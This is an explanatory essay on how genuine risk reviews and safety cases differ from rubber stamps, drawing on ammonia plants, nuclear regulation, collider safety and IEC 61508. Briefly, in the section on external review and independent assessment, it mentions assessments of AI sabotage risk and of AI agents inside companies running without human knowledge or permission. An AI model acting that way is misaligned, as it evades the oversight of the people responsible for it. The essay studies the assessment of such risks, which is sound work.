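# Independent and Insider Review of Catastrophic Risk: What Makes a Risk Assessment Genuine

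## What a risk review is and who can carry it out

A risk review examines the claim that a dangerous technology or activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers and officials review reactors before they start up and spacecraft before they launch. Scientists have reviewed particle colliders, and outside researchers now review the risk reports of companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some reviews could have rejected the claim, while others are formalities. Both kinds can conclude that the risk is acceptable, so nobody can judge a review by its verdict alone.

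### Hazard, risk and safety case

People who work in safety distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though in everyday speech the words are near synonyms. HSE's *Overview*, a guide for employers from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines a hazard as whatever could cause injury or illness, and the risk as how likely it is to harm someone and how seriously. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, from the Irish Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of water spilled in a room. The water is a slipping hazard, and a barrier that keeps people out reduces the risk to a minimum without removing the hazard.

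Suppose a frozen-food factory wants to install a tank of liquid ammonia for its cold store. Ammonia is a good refrigerant, but it is also a poisonous gas, which makes it a hazard. The risk depends on how often such a tank leaks, how far the gas would drift and how many people would be in its path.

To assess a risk is to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. At a factory that uses ammonia as a refrigerant, engineers identify the ways it could escape (a corroded weld, a forklift that hits a pipe, an operator who opens the wrong valve), then analyse how often each might happen and whom it would hurt. Assessment is one part of the risk management cycle. The factory must also judge whether the risk is acceptable, preferably against an acceptance criterion (a level of risk or standard of proof set beforehand), reduce the risk where it can, and monitor whether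 the measures work. In HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*, the first question about control is whether the employer can get rid of the hazard altogether, so the factory should consider a less poisonous refrigerant before it considers gas detectors. British law requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", not to remove every risk. HSE explains this as balancing the risk against the money, time or trouble of controlling it.

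Mistakes early in the cycle carry through to the end. If nobody thought of the forklift, even careful weld calculations will not correct the omission.

In many industries where an accident could kill a large number of people, the operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a trail from claims through arguments to evidence, according to its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). For the ammonia tank, one claim might be that the relief valve will vent gas fast enough to stop the tank from bursting in a fire. The argument would be that the valve's capacity exceeds the greatest flow a fire could produce, and the evidence would be the manufacturer's test record and a calculation of that flow. A reviewer can find fault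 in several places. The test record may be wrong, it may be for a different valve, or the claim may be true and still leave the neighbours exposed to the gas that the valve releases.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend the same tool to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They insist that a safety case must be about outcomes rather than procedure, so a factory that has tested its tank by the best available methods must still explain why the results mean the tank is safe enough. They also assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In their account, the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides, although sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. They concede that there is little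 empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics object that an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review effectively, so the document gives false assurance. If the critics are right about the difficulty, the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it.

### The test for a rubber stamp

A review is a rubber stamp if it would have approved the safety case even if the case had been unsound.

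If the relief valve on an ammonia tank is half the size it should be and the safety case gives the wrong capacity, an engineer who recalculates the flow and reads the plate on the valve will find the mistake. An auditor who checks only that the case has a chapter on pressure relief, with the right signatures, will approve the small valve just as he would have approved the correct one. His approval of the valve is a rubber stamp, even if he is honest and hard-working and spent longer on the job than the engineer. The 2009 Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, found that audits tend to look at the process behind a safety case and neglect the substance. ONR reproduces this criticism, along with a former railway inspector's evidence that auditors seldom ask whether the case itself is adequate.

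The test has a counterpart in the philosophy of science. Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, argues that a claim has evidence behind it only once it has passed a severe test, meaning an analysis that could have found it flawed. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives two conditions for a hypothesis H and a set of data. H must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that H would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo developed the idea for statistics, but it applies easily to risk reviews. Suppose H is "the tank is safe enough" and approval counts as passing. A rubber stamp meets the first condition but fails the second, because it would approve the tank even if the tank were unsafe.

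Mayo points out that a claim can be probable yet badly tested. Most ammonia tanks never burst, so this one will probably be fine, and years without an accident would not show that the auditor had done anything useful. Mayo also denies that a claim is well tested merely because somebody "sincerely" tried to find its flaws, since the attempt may have had little chance of finding them. She warns, too, against testing a claim only against a weak rival. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly shows that 90% of them are white. Similarly, proof that the new tank leaks less than the old one does not rule out most of the ways in which the new one could be dangerous.

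A severe test finds a flaw only when there is one, and always when there is, so a reviewer who objects to everything is no better than one who approves everything. How much confidence an approval should add can be calculated from how often the reviewer approves sound cases and how often they approve unsound ones. This can vary between faults within a single review. For example, a metallurgist's approval may be excellent evidence about the quality of the welds but no evidence about how the night shift is run.

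### Why honest insiders err

Insider review is review by people who made, run or stand to gain from the thing assessed. It fails fairly often even when everyone involved is honest. The engineers who designed the ammonia system have worked from the same drawings for a year, so they are unlikely to question what they all assumed at the start. ONR's list of common problems for its inspectors includes unsupported assumptions that enter a safety case early and that later chapters treat as fact. One example is the assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart that a fire would spare one of them. A colleague who sat through the same meetings will probably miss it too. This is a shared error, a mistake that author and reviewer both make because they have the same training, data, assumptions or interests.

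Hope for a particular result also biases risk assessments. ONR describes a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away, and in which expert judgement usually favours the plant when evidence is lacking. ONR points out that, across many judgements, some ought to go against the plant. A safety case that resolves every doubtful point in the plant's favour therefore deserves suspicion, even if each judgement looks reasonable alone.

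The team is also under schedule pressure, because the tank is on order, production starts in October, and a redesign would cost more than anyone wants to spend. Under this pressure, a team may settle on a design before considering the alternatives, write the justification afterwards, and put the awkward question about the valve on a list of future actions with no firm date. ONR has encountered all three problems.

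Insiders nevertheless know things that no outsider will find in the file, such as which alarm the operators silence because it goes off every night, and where the pipework differs from the drawing. HSE tells employers to involve their workers when they look for hazards, and to consider maintenance and cleaning as well as normal running. The Nimrod Review criticised safety cases that lacked the knowledge of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It quoted a senior commander who added that these crews also have the greatest personal interest in safety. His point complicates any simple distrust of insiders, because an operator who works beside a tank risks damage to his lungs, while a project manager risks missing a deadline.

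### Reviewers in order of distance

The project team is the best-informed reviewer, but it can lose money, time and reputation if the review goes against the project. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) allows such people to give advice, which may come from someone who is responsible for the activity or has a stake in it. Good advice prevents bad decisions, but the regulator also wants independent challenge from someone whose job is to question a decision and require a justification for it.

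Employees of the same organisation can supply that challenge if they are outside the project and its line of management, an arrangement known as internal independent review. ONR treats people as independent when they have no direct management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in the ideas or decisions. Its reason is that the pressures on a line manager conflict with the demands of safety. At the factory, the reviewer might be an engineer from head office who reports to the board through the safety director. She can walk onto the site, open any file and recognise the company's bad habits. But the company pays her salary, and she may suffer with everyone else if the cold store fails as a business. Independence comes in degrees, which some industries define formally.

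Staff of other companies in the industry are a step further removed from the plant. An engineer from a rival cold store knows ammonia plants well and gains nothing from this one. But he may be lenient, because the factory's engineers could be reviewing his plant next year. An industry with common suppliers and design rules also has common blind spots. ONR regards a willingness to invite in other nuclear operators as a sign of a mature organisation, and suggests bringing in qualified people from other industries when a company wants a truly diverse view.

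A hired outside firm has seen many plants and may have specialists the factory could never employ. But it relies largely on the client for information about this tank, and it could lose the next contract if the client dislikes its findings. The Nimrod Review harshly criticised consultants who wrote safety cases in back offices with little practical knowledge of the aircraft, sometimes without ever having visited one. It observed that such cases tended to give the answer the customer wanted. Consultants who review a case rather than write it have the same kind of client. When such a review is badly arranged, the reviewers lack an insider's knowledge and are still not free to reach their own judgement.

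If a government or another outside body appoints the panel, the project doesn't choose its own judges. Panel members can usually object without risking their livelihoods, though they may care about their standing with colleagues or the future of a field where they have spent their careers. But they have only a few months, see only the documents they ask for, and must first find out what to ask for.

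Regulators have legal authority. Buhl and colleagues note that some regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they grant a licence, which gives them the power to stop an activity until an objection is resolved. Regulators also see the whole industry, but companies tend to know more about their own technology. A regulator that learns about safety mainly from industry may build up less expertise of its own and become more willing to do companies favours, a process known as regulatory capture. Regulators can also suffer politically for allowing an accident or causing a delay, and they don't always consider only safety. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation keeps considerations such as government policy out of the operator's safety argument, but may take them into account in its own decisions.

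Reviewers further from the work tend to know less about it and to be freer to object, but this pattern is uneven, and a hired firm may have less freedom than an engineer from head office. This is a good reason to use more than one reviewer. ONR asks for diverse challenge that deliberately duplicates other checks, and does not want it to come from only one function.

### External review and independent assessment

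Outsiders can do two different jobs. In an external review, they examine an argument that the organisation has written. In an independent assessment, they ask their own questions and build their own case about the risk. An external reviewer of the ammonia tank starts from the factory's safety case, checks the valve calculation and asks why forklifts aren't mentioned. An independent assessor starts from the site, and may conclude that the tank is sound and the real danger is the lorry that fills it, which the factory left outside the scope of its safety case.

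METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has done both. METR (2025) is an external review of a report in which the developer Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR commented on the evidence and reasoning and disagreed in places, but accepted the overall conclusion. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) is an independent assessment. METR put its own question to four companies, asking whether AI agents working inside them could start running without human knowledge or permission. It tested the companies' most capable internal models itself and wrote its own account of the risk.

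An independent assessment is better placed to find a hazard that the organisation overlooked. It also costs more, needs wider access, and can go wrong if the assessors lack local knowledge. An external review uses what the organisation knows and tests the argument the decision will rest on, but the organisation has already chosen the questions.

Outside assessors can also have something to lose, even if they aren't paid. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and assessments, but it acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

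External reviewers sometimes object. METR (2026) examined a later Anthropic report on the risk from AI that automates research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This is some evidence that METR's earlier agreement was not automatic. But the conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it is poor, so finding out how large the risk is requires assessing the risk itself.

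## How much a favourable review should reassure

An approval is evidence that a safety case is sound, but it can be surprisingly weak evidence.

### What one approval adds

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the safety cases in an industry have a serious flaw, and that an insider review objects to 20% of the flawed cases and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound, so the review approves 80 flawed cases and 855 sound ones. About 8.6% of its 935 approvals are therefore mistakes. A favourable review should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw only from 10% to about 8.6%.

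More thorough reviewers object to 80% of the flawed cases and 10% of the sound ones. They approve 20 flawed cases and 810 sound ones, so a case they approve has a 2.4% chance of being flawed.

| Review | Flawed cases approved, of 100 | Sound cases approved, of 900 | Chance of a flaw after approval | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 100 | 900 | 10% | (never objects) |
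| Insider review | 80 | 855 | 8.6% | 31% |
| Searching review | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 47% |

The insiders' objections are much better evidence than their approvals. When they object, the chance of a flaw triples, so a manager who rightly takes little comfort from their approval should still take their objections seriously. A drawback of the searching review is that it objects to 90 sound cases, twice as many as the insiders do, and slightly more than half of its objections are mistaken.

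The result also depends on how many safety cases are flawed to begin with. In a young industry where half are flawed, a case approved by the same searching review would still have an 18% chance of being flawed.

Nobody can look up these rates for a real reviewer, but the reviewer's record gives some evidence about them. If 10% of cases are flawed, the searching review objects to 17% of all cases and has only about a 2% chance of approving 20 in a row, compared with about 26% for the insider review. A long run of approvals therefore suggests either that the industry is unusually good or that the reviewer is unusually easy to please, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which.

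### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer improves these numbers less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of flawed cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are shared errors. Out of 100 flawed cases, both reviewers miss the same 10 for the same reason. Each misses another 10 of the remaining 90 for reasons of their own, and those misses coincide by chance in about one case. Both reviewers therefore miss about 11%, nearly three times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding more reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge could never bring the figure below 10%.

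If the two reviewers each object to 10% of sound cases, independently of each other, a case they both approve has a 0.5% chance of being flawed when their misses are unrelated, and a 1.5% chance when half their misses are shared. With only one such reviewer, the chance is 2.4%, so adding a second helps somewhat even when half their misses are shared.

Four design reviews missed an elementary mistake in a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. The American laboratory Fermilab had built the magnet as one of a row of three that focus the particle beams. Inside each magnet, supports hold a heavy cold core in place within an outer vessel. Under some conditions, the pressure in the row pushes the core lengthwise, and the supports have to resist that force. On 27 March 2007, the supports broke during a pressure test in the collider tunnel.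 Fermilab (2007) found that its designers had left the lengthwise force out of the design and that no review had identified it as an issue. Fermilab's director, Pier Oddone, wrote that the laboratory was "dumbfounded" to have missed such a simple balance of forces.

The reviewers came from Fermilab, which built the magnet, and from other American national laboratories and CERN, according to ScienceBlog's *Catastrophic Magnet Failure at CERN's New Accelerator*, a reprint of Fermilab's first statement. They could have done the calculation. The day after the failure, engineers at Fermilab and at CERN independently worked out that the supports were too weak. Fermilab later explained that the designers had failed to take the force into account, and that nobody had made a mathematical mistake.

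If four independent reviews each missed 20% of flaws, a flaw would get past all four only once in 625 times. This case is famous because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such reviews fail. Still, shared error is a more plausible explanation than four independent misses.

Fermilab had tested every magnet individually, but those tests, like the reviews, missed the force because it doesn't arise in a single magnet. The first pressure test of the three magnets and their supply box as an assembly exposed the flaw. Unlike the reviews, that test didn't depend on anyone thinking of the force beforehand. Engineers then reinforced the supports, and in July a repaired set of magnets withstood 25 atmospheres for an hour (Fermilab, *Updates on LHC inner triplet failure*, 2007).

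Researchers can measure shared error more easily in AI models than in engineering panels, because they can put the same thousands of questions to every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the same is true of people, recruiting the best experts from several institutions might not remove shared error.

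A second judge that works differently can still repeat the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two ways of using AI to mark written answers against a list of criteria. Ordinary language models reason before they give a verdict, whereas "decision models" only return a probability for each permitted answer. On the mistakes that one decision model, Jev, had made most confidently, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to one of the faster, cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable settings. "Wrong" here means different from the human markers, whose own judgements vary, so some of the agreement may reflect faults in the human marks. But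 anyone who plans to have one AI model check another's safety analysis should first measure how often the two are wrong on the same cases.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Reviewers are often asked to approve a number, such as a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that we should not treat this number as the actual risk, because it is calculated on the assumption that the report's argument is sound, and that assumption may be wrong.

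Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. The report supplies only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest reason would be a flaw in the argument.

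The same formula applies to a claim that a disaster is impossible. Such a claim means only that P(X|A) is zero, and P(X) can still be above zero.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start from retractions of scientific papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. A paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted, so they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. They also admit that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer mistakes. Biomedical papers are a rough guide to a physics safety report, which more people may have checked, but only a very large correction would bring one in a thousand near one in a billion.

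The correction matters only when the estimated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. Allowing for a possible flaw might raise a 10% risk to 10.001%, a negligible change, but the same addition would double a risk of 0.001%. Even then, an extra one in a million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths but not if it is a house fire.

A good review helps because it lowers P(not A). In the earlier example, 10% of safety cases are flawed. With the same one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, the second term is one in 10,000 before any review. The insiders' approval reduces it to about one in 12,000, and approval by the searching review reduces it to about one in 40,000, provided that the flaws it misses are no more dangerous than those it catches. Refining the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost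 no difference.

Researchers on software safety have made a similar point. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and that a safety case needs a formal treatment of confidence. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers are 90% confident that a system has a one in ten million chance of a mishap per mission. If they are wrong, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. They should therefore put the chance at about one in a thousand, almost all of which comes from their 10% doubt. Strigini (2023) calls the idea that a verified claim is true a fiction, and suggests that people maintain it for simplicity and because of commercial and political pressure.

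### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways in which an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newtonian mechanics as the theory. The model applies it to this asteroid, with measured positions, speeds and masses and a decision about which other planets to include. The calculation then works out the answer. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, so Newtonian mechanics will do for an asteroid but not for the electrons in an atom. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the probability that the whole argument holds is

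P(T, M, C) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

Here the authors assume that arithmetical slips are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate.

Calculation errors are common even when people have good reason to be careful. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to be more reliable, but not by many orders of magnitude, and they consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

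Small error rates add up in a long argument. A 1999 analysis of whether a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. They conclude that this would easily overshadow the estimate. But an error in the argument doesn't mean that a catastrophe will happen, so the 0.3% still has to be multiplied by P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given an error. The product exceeds two in a billion only if that probability is above about one in 1.5 million, and a physicist could reasonably believe that it is lower.

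The error in the Castle Bravo test was in the model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a nuclear device that its designers at Los Alamos expected to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model of the explosion left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. As with the magnet, the analysis was missing something, and a second team could have repeated every calculation without finding the mistake. The designers were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high, so skill and seriousness don't rule out this kind of error.

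When the theory itself is wrong, even a very good reviewer from the same period may be unable to notice. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, was then unknown. A geologist who ignored it today would be making a modelling error, which a colleague could correct.

### Does the argument prove too much?

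This reasoning does not forbid everything, even though any argument could be flawed. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can describe a plausible way for that to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. A proposed mechanism gives a reason to think one possibility is more likely than the other. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, makes a similar point about a physicist who joked that quantum mechanics allowed a tiny chance of the LHC producing dragons. The LHC's critics had relied on published theories on which the machine could make black holes, not on the fact that quantum mechanics makes almost anything possible. Reviewers still have to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts.

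A second objection is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general. But when P(X|A) is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher, so almost any value of P(X|not A) will raise the total. An estimate close to certainty would fall for the same reason. Johnson adds that safety reports often give an upper bound, which the public may mistake for an estimate. The risk could be far smaller than a bound of one in a billion. This is a fair warning about the first term in the formula, but it doesn't change the second.

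P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The formula is a theorem of probability, but the thousandfold increase in their example depends on their guess at this value. If the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand, but a flawed argument leaves only a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the total is about two in a billion, only double the report's figure.

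They answer by asking how low P(X|not A) would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. In their LHC example, with a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw and an assumed limit on expected deaths, it would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume so low a value without a substantial argument, and that the experiment's defenders should supply one. This is a reasonable demand, although a physicist might answer that 0.15% is a very high probability for the end of the world, even if one particular safety report is wrong.

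Later writers disagree about whether such numbers mean much. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay mainly about AI, argues that the evidence often can't settle what they should be. A year without a catastrophe fits both a theory that predicts one later and a theory that predicts none, so people who start with different assumptions keep disagreeing. The essay makes an exception for asteroids, because measurements of their orbits bear directly on the risk. In a debate about the long-term future, Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to giving an implausible claim a sizeable probability without new evidence. The same objection could apply to anyone who simply writes one in a thousand for P(X|not A).

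Johnson uses the argument of Ord and colleagues with even higher error rates. He suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the LHC safety assessment was mistaken, which he says makes up most of the upper limit on the risk. The limit is so high because it allows for the possibility that a flawed assessment means certain disaster, but Johnson accepts that a flaw would not make the collider dangerous. He advises courts to reason qualitatively instead about the pressures on the experts and the complexity of their argument, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias.

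It helps to consider separately each way the argument might fail. Most mistakes in the safety case for an ammonia tank would leave the neighbours safe, but an undersized relief valve would not. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, discusses improbable scientific theories on which a catastrophe is likely. If such a theory has a one in 100,000 chance of being true and makes the catastrophe as likely as not, it alone adds one in 200,000 to the total probability. A reviewer can argue about whether one in 100,000 is the right probability for that theory, which is more productive than arguing about the unknown in general.

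Ord and colleagues also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and we should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Making the argument more reliable

They first recommend testing a risk estimate on smaller, more common accidents, because the method that predicts the rare disaster should also predict their observed rate. They then recommend replication. People who repeat the calculations independently are likely to catch wrong units and arithmetic errors, but they won't catch an omission from the model, as Castle Bravo shows.

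For errors of theory and model, they recommend separate arguments that reach the same conclusion. A 2008 paper on the LHC argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong the survival of certain dense stars still ruled out a rapid disaster. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Strigini proposes something similar for engineers, which he calls "backup claims". In his example, a backup claim that guaranteed a one in 10,000 chance of mishap even if the main claim failed would reduce the overall chance from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. With only 90% confidence in the backup claim, the overall chance would be about one in 10,000, still a tenfold improvement. He points out that safety analyses often already contain unused material for such claims.

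Ord and colleagues think that methods like these could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That is optimistic unless the arguments and the people are largely independent. In the earlier example, where reviewers shared half of their misses, a second reviewer cut the number of flaws that got through by less than half.

They also suggest using opposed teams to counter unconscious bias. A blue team attempts an objective assessment, a red team tries to demonstrate that there is a danger, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. This gives some people the job of looking for danger, but it may not add to what the teams know. Engineers asked to find ways the Fermilab magnet could fail might well have considered which way the pressure would push it, but they would probably have had much the same training as the reviewers who never considered it.

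## Choosing reviewers who are both independent and competent

A reviewer has to know enough to find a mistake and be free enough to report it. The engineer who designed the pipework for the ammonia tank may not be free enough, and someone who has never worked with refrigeration may not know enough. Britain's nuclear regulator has set out what it expects for both competence and independence. A standard for engineers who build automatic safety systems calls for greater independence as the danger grows, and American nuclear companies review one another.

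### What counts as independent

ONR defines independence as "freedom from conditions that threaten" a person's ability to do the job without bias. An inspector can check such conditions, including whom an engineer works for and what she worked on last year, more easily than he can tell whether she is fair-minded.

ONR's conditions of no line responsibility, no vested interest and no part in the earlier decisions exclude different people. The factory's production manager fails because he is responsible for the tank. The finance director isn't responsible for it, but she has a vested interest if her bonus depends on an October opening. A retired engineer who chose the design five years ago may have neither problem, but she took part in the decision, though her knowledge of the tank makes her the most tempting of the three to appoint. If she overlooked the forklift then, she will probably overlook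 it again.

ONR also expects independent reviewers to understand an issue well enough to see it from another angle and dispute the reasoning. The site licence requires them to have suitable qualifications and experience, like anyone else whose duties may affect safety. ONR expects their training to cover influencing skills too, because a reviewer who finds an undersized valve still has to persuade a director that it matters.

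Many nuclear companies now have a permanent in-house team for this work. In the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), senior executives from the British nuclear industry recommend giving the team authority to "go anywhere, look at anything", including the company's other, less independent checks. They recommend that someone at the top of the company endorse this mandate and that the mandate list any exclusions. The industry has also introduced a professional qualification for people who do this work.

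The guide is voluntary, and the Forum accepts that the design of the team will depend partly on the company's "appetite" for oversight. That is realistic, but companies with little appetite for oversight may need it most.

### The outsider on the nuclear safety committee

Licence Condition 13 requires every British nuclear site licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide*, the committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent member, and deputies should not count towards the five. A committee with only one independent member therefore can't hold a valid meeting when that person is absent, although a company may have approved arrangements for getting advice on an urgent safety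 proposal.

The company appoints the members but must send ONR their qualifications, current posts and experience, and ONR can reject any of them. Together, the members must be able to advise on any matter they are likely to consider. The mix of expertise they need therefore changes over the life of a site, since dismantling a reactor involves different problems from building one.

A member is not independent if he benefits, or is likely to benefit, from the company beyond his committee fees. This rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Someone whose firm works for the company may qualify only if effective barriers inside the firm separate him from that work. ONR is more relaxed about other insiders. It allows people from a sister company to sit as independent members if the overall balance is right, and it accepts retired staff if the committee has another independent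 member.

In a meeting of five, one outsider could be outnumbered by four insiders. This matters less because the committee only advises and executives make the decisions. ONR expects the chair to record differences of professional opinion, and the company must send ONR a full record within 14 days. A lone dissenter can therefore bring an objection to the regulator's attention without winning a vote.

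An outside reviewer first has to notice a problem, though, and no single outsider is an expert on reactor physics, welding and shift patterns. ONR therefore also wants internal members who feel able to challenge the company even though they depend on it. Others peer review individual safety cases in detail, and ONR wants the committee to look beyond those cases to matters such as staff cuts, outsourcing and the health of suppliers.

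### How reviewers drift into the project team

The peer reviewer of a nuclear safety case should be competent in its subject and separate from both its authors and its checkers. A checker works for the author and confirms that the figures are right, so the checker has helped to produce the case and has a reason to think it sound.

A reviewer who starts out independent may not stay independent. ONR wants challenge to come early enough for the company to act on it, so a sensible project team will talk to the reviewer before the design is final. The team might ask whether he would accept one large relief valve on the ammonia tank instead of two small ones. He says he probably would, and suggests where to put it. After six months of such conversations, he is reviewing a design he helped to choose. He no longer meets ONR's condition about earlier decisions, although his job title is the same and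 nobody has behaved badly.

Under the British nuclear industry's guide to peer review of safety cases, a reviewer who sees an unfinished proposal should "not object" to it, rather than agree to it. If he agrees to the single valve, he may later feel bound to defend it, whereas not objecting means only that he sees no reason yet to stop work, and he can still reject the finished case. ONR similarly holds that nobody should require a nuclear safety committee to agree to, endorse or approve anything, because that could undermine its advisory role.

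Careful wording protects the reviewer more than the project, because a manager who hears "no objection" may still order the valve, and a change will be expensive by the time the finished case arrives. The reviewer should then ignore any remark that the valve is already on order or that he is the only person holding things up, since neither affects whether the valve is big enough. But a remark that another factory has used the same valve for ten years might be evidence, so he should ask for that factory's records and find out whether its tank is the same size.

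A company can also give the two jobs to different people. ONR expects a clear separation between those who advise line managers and those who provide independent challenge, if necessary in separate teams. One engineer can then work with the project team and help it avoid mistakes, while another sees the design only when there is an argument to test. This costs more, and a small company may not have two people who understand the subject.

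### More distance for greater danger

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a gas detector that closes the valves on an ammonia tank. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which one or more people judge whether the system makes the plant as safe as it should. They recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

How independent the assessors must be from the project depends on the danger. The International Electrotechnical Commission used two scales in a late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997). The first is the harm that would follow if the safety system failed when needed. The second is the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and measures how reliable the system has to be. For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 2 means it should fail less than once in every hundred times it is needed, and each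 higher level divides that limit by ten.

| Consequence if the system fails | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury or one death | 2 | Independent person, or independent department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
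| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

Consequences determine how independent the assessor must be for the initial hazard analysis and for later operation and modification, while the SIL determines this for the design of the safety system and its software. If a system performs several safety functions, the highest SIL among them applies.

An independent person can work in the same department as the designers but must have no part in the activity under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation has its own management and resources. A company can depart from these strong recommendations and choose a less independent assessor, but it should explain why in writing.

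A system's novelty, as well as its danger, affects how independent its assessor should be. IEC lists complexity, new technology, a lack of standard features and a lack of experience with similar designs as reasons to choose the more independent assessor. This makes sense because the designers' experience is a poorer guide to a new kind of system. But novelty also makes competent outsiders harder to find, since few people outside the project will have worked on anything like it.

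A large manufacturer's own safety division can count as an "independent organisation", the highest category, if it has separate management and resources. It may qualify despite having the same owner as the designers, because the categories describe separation from the project. Other companies have to hire outsiders just to find an "independent person", according to customer guidance from Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment.

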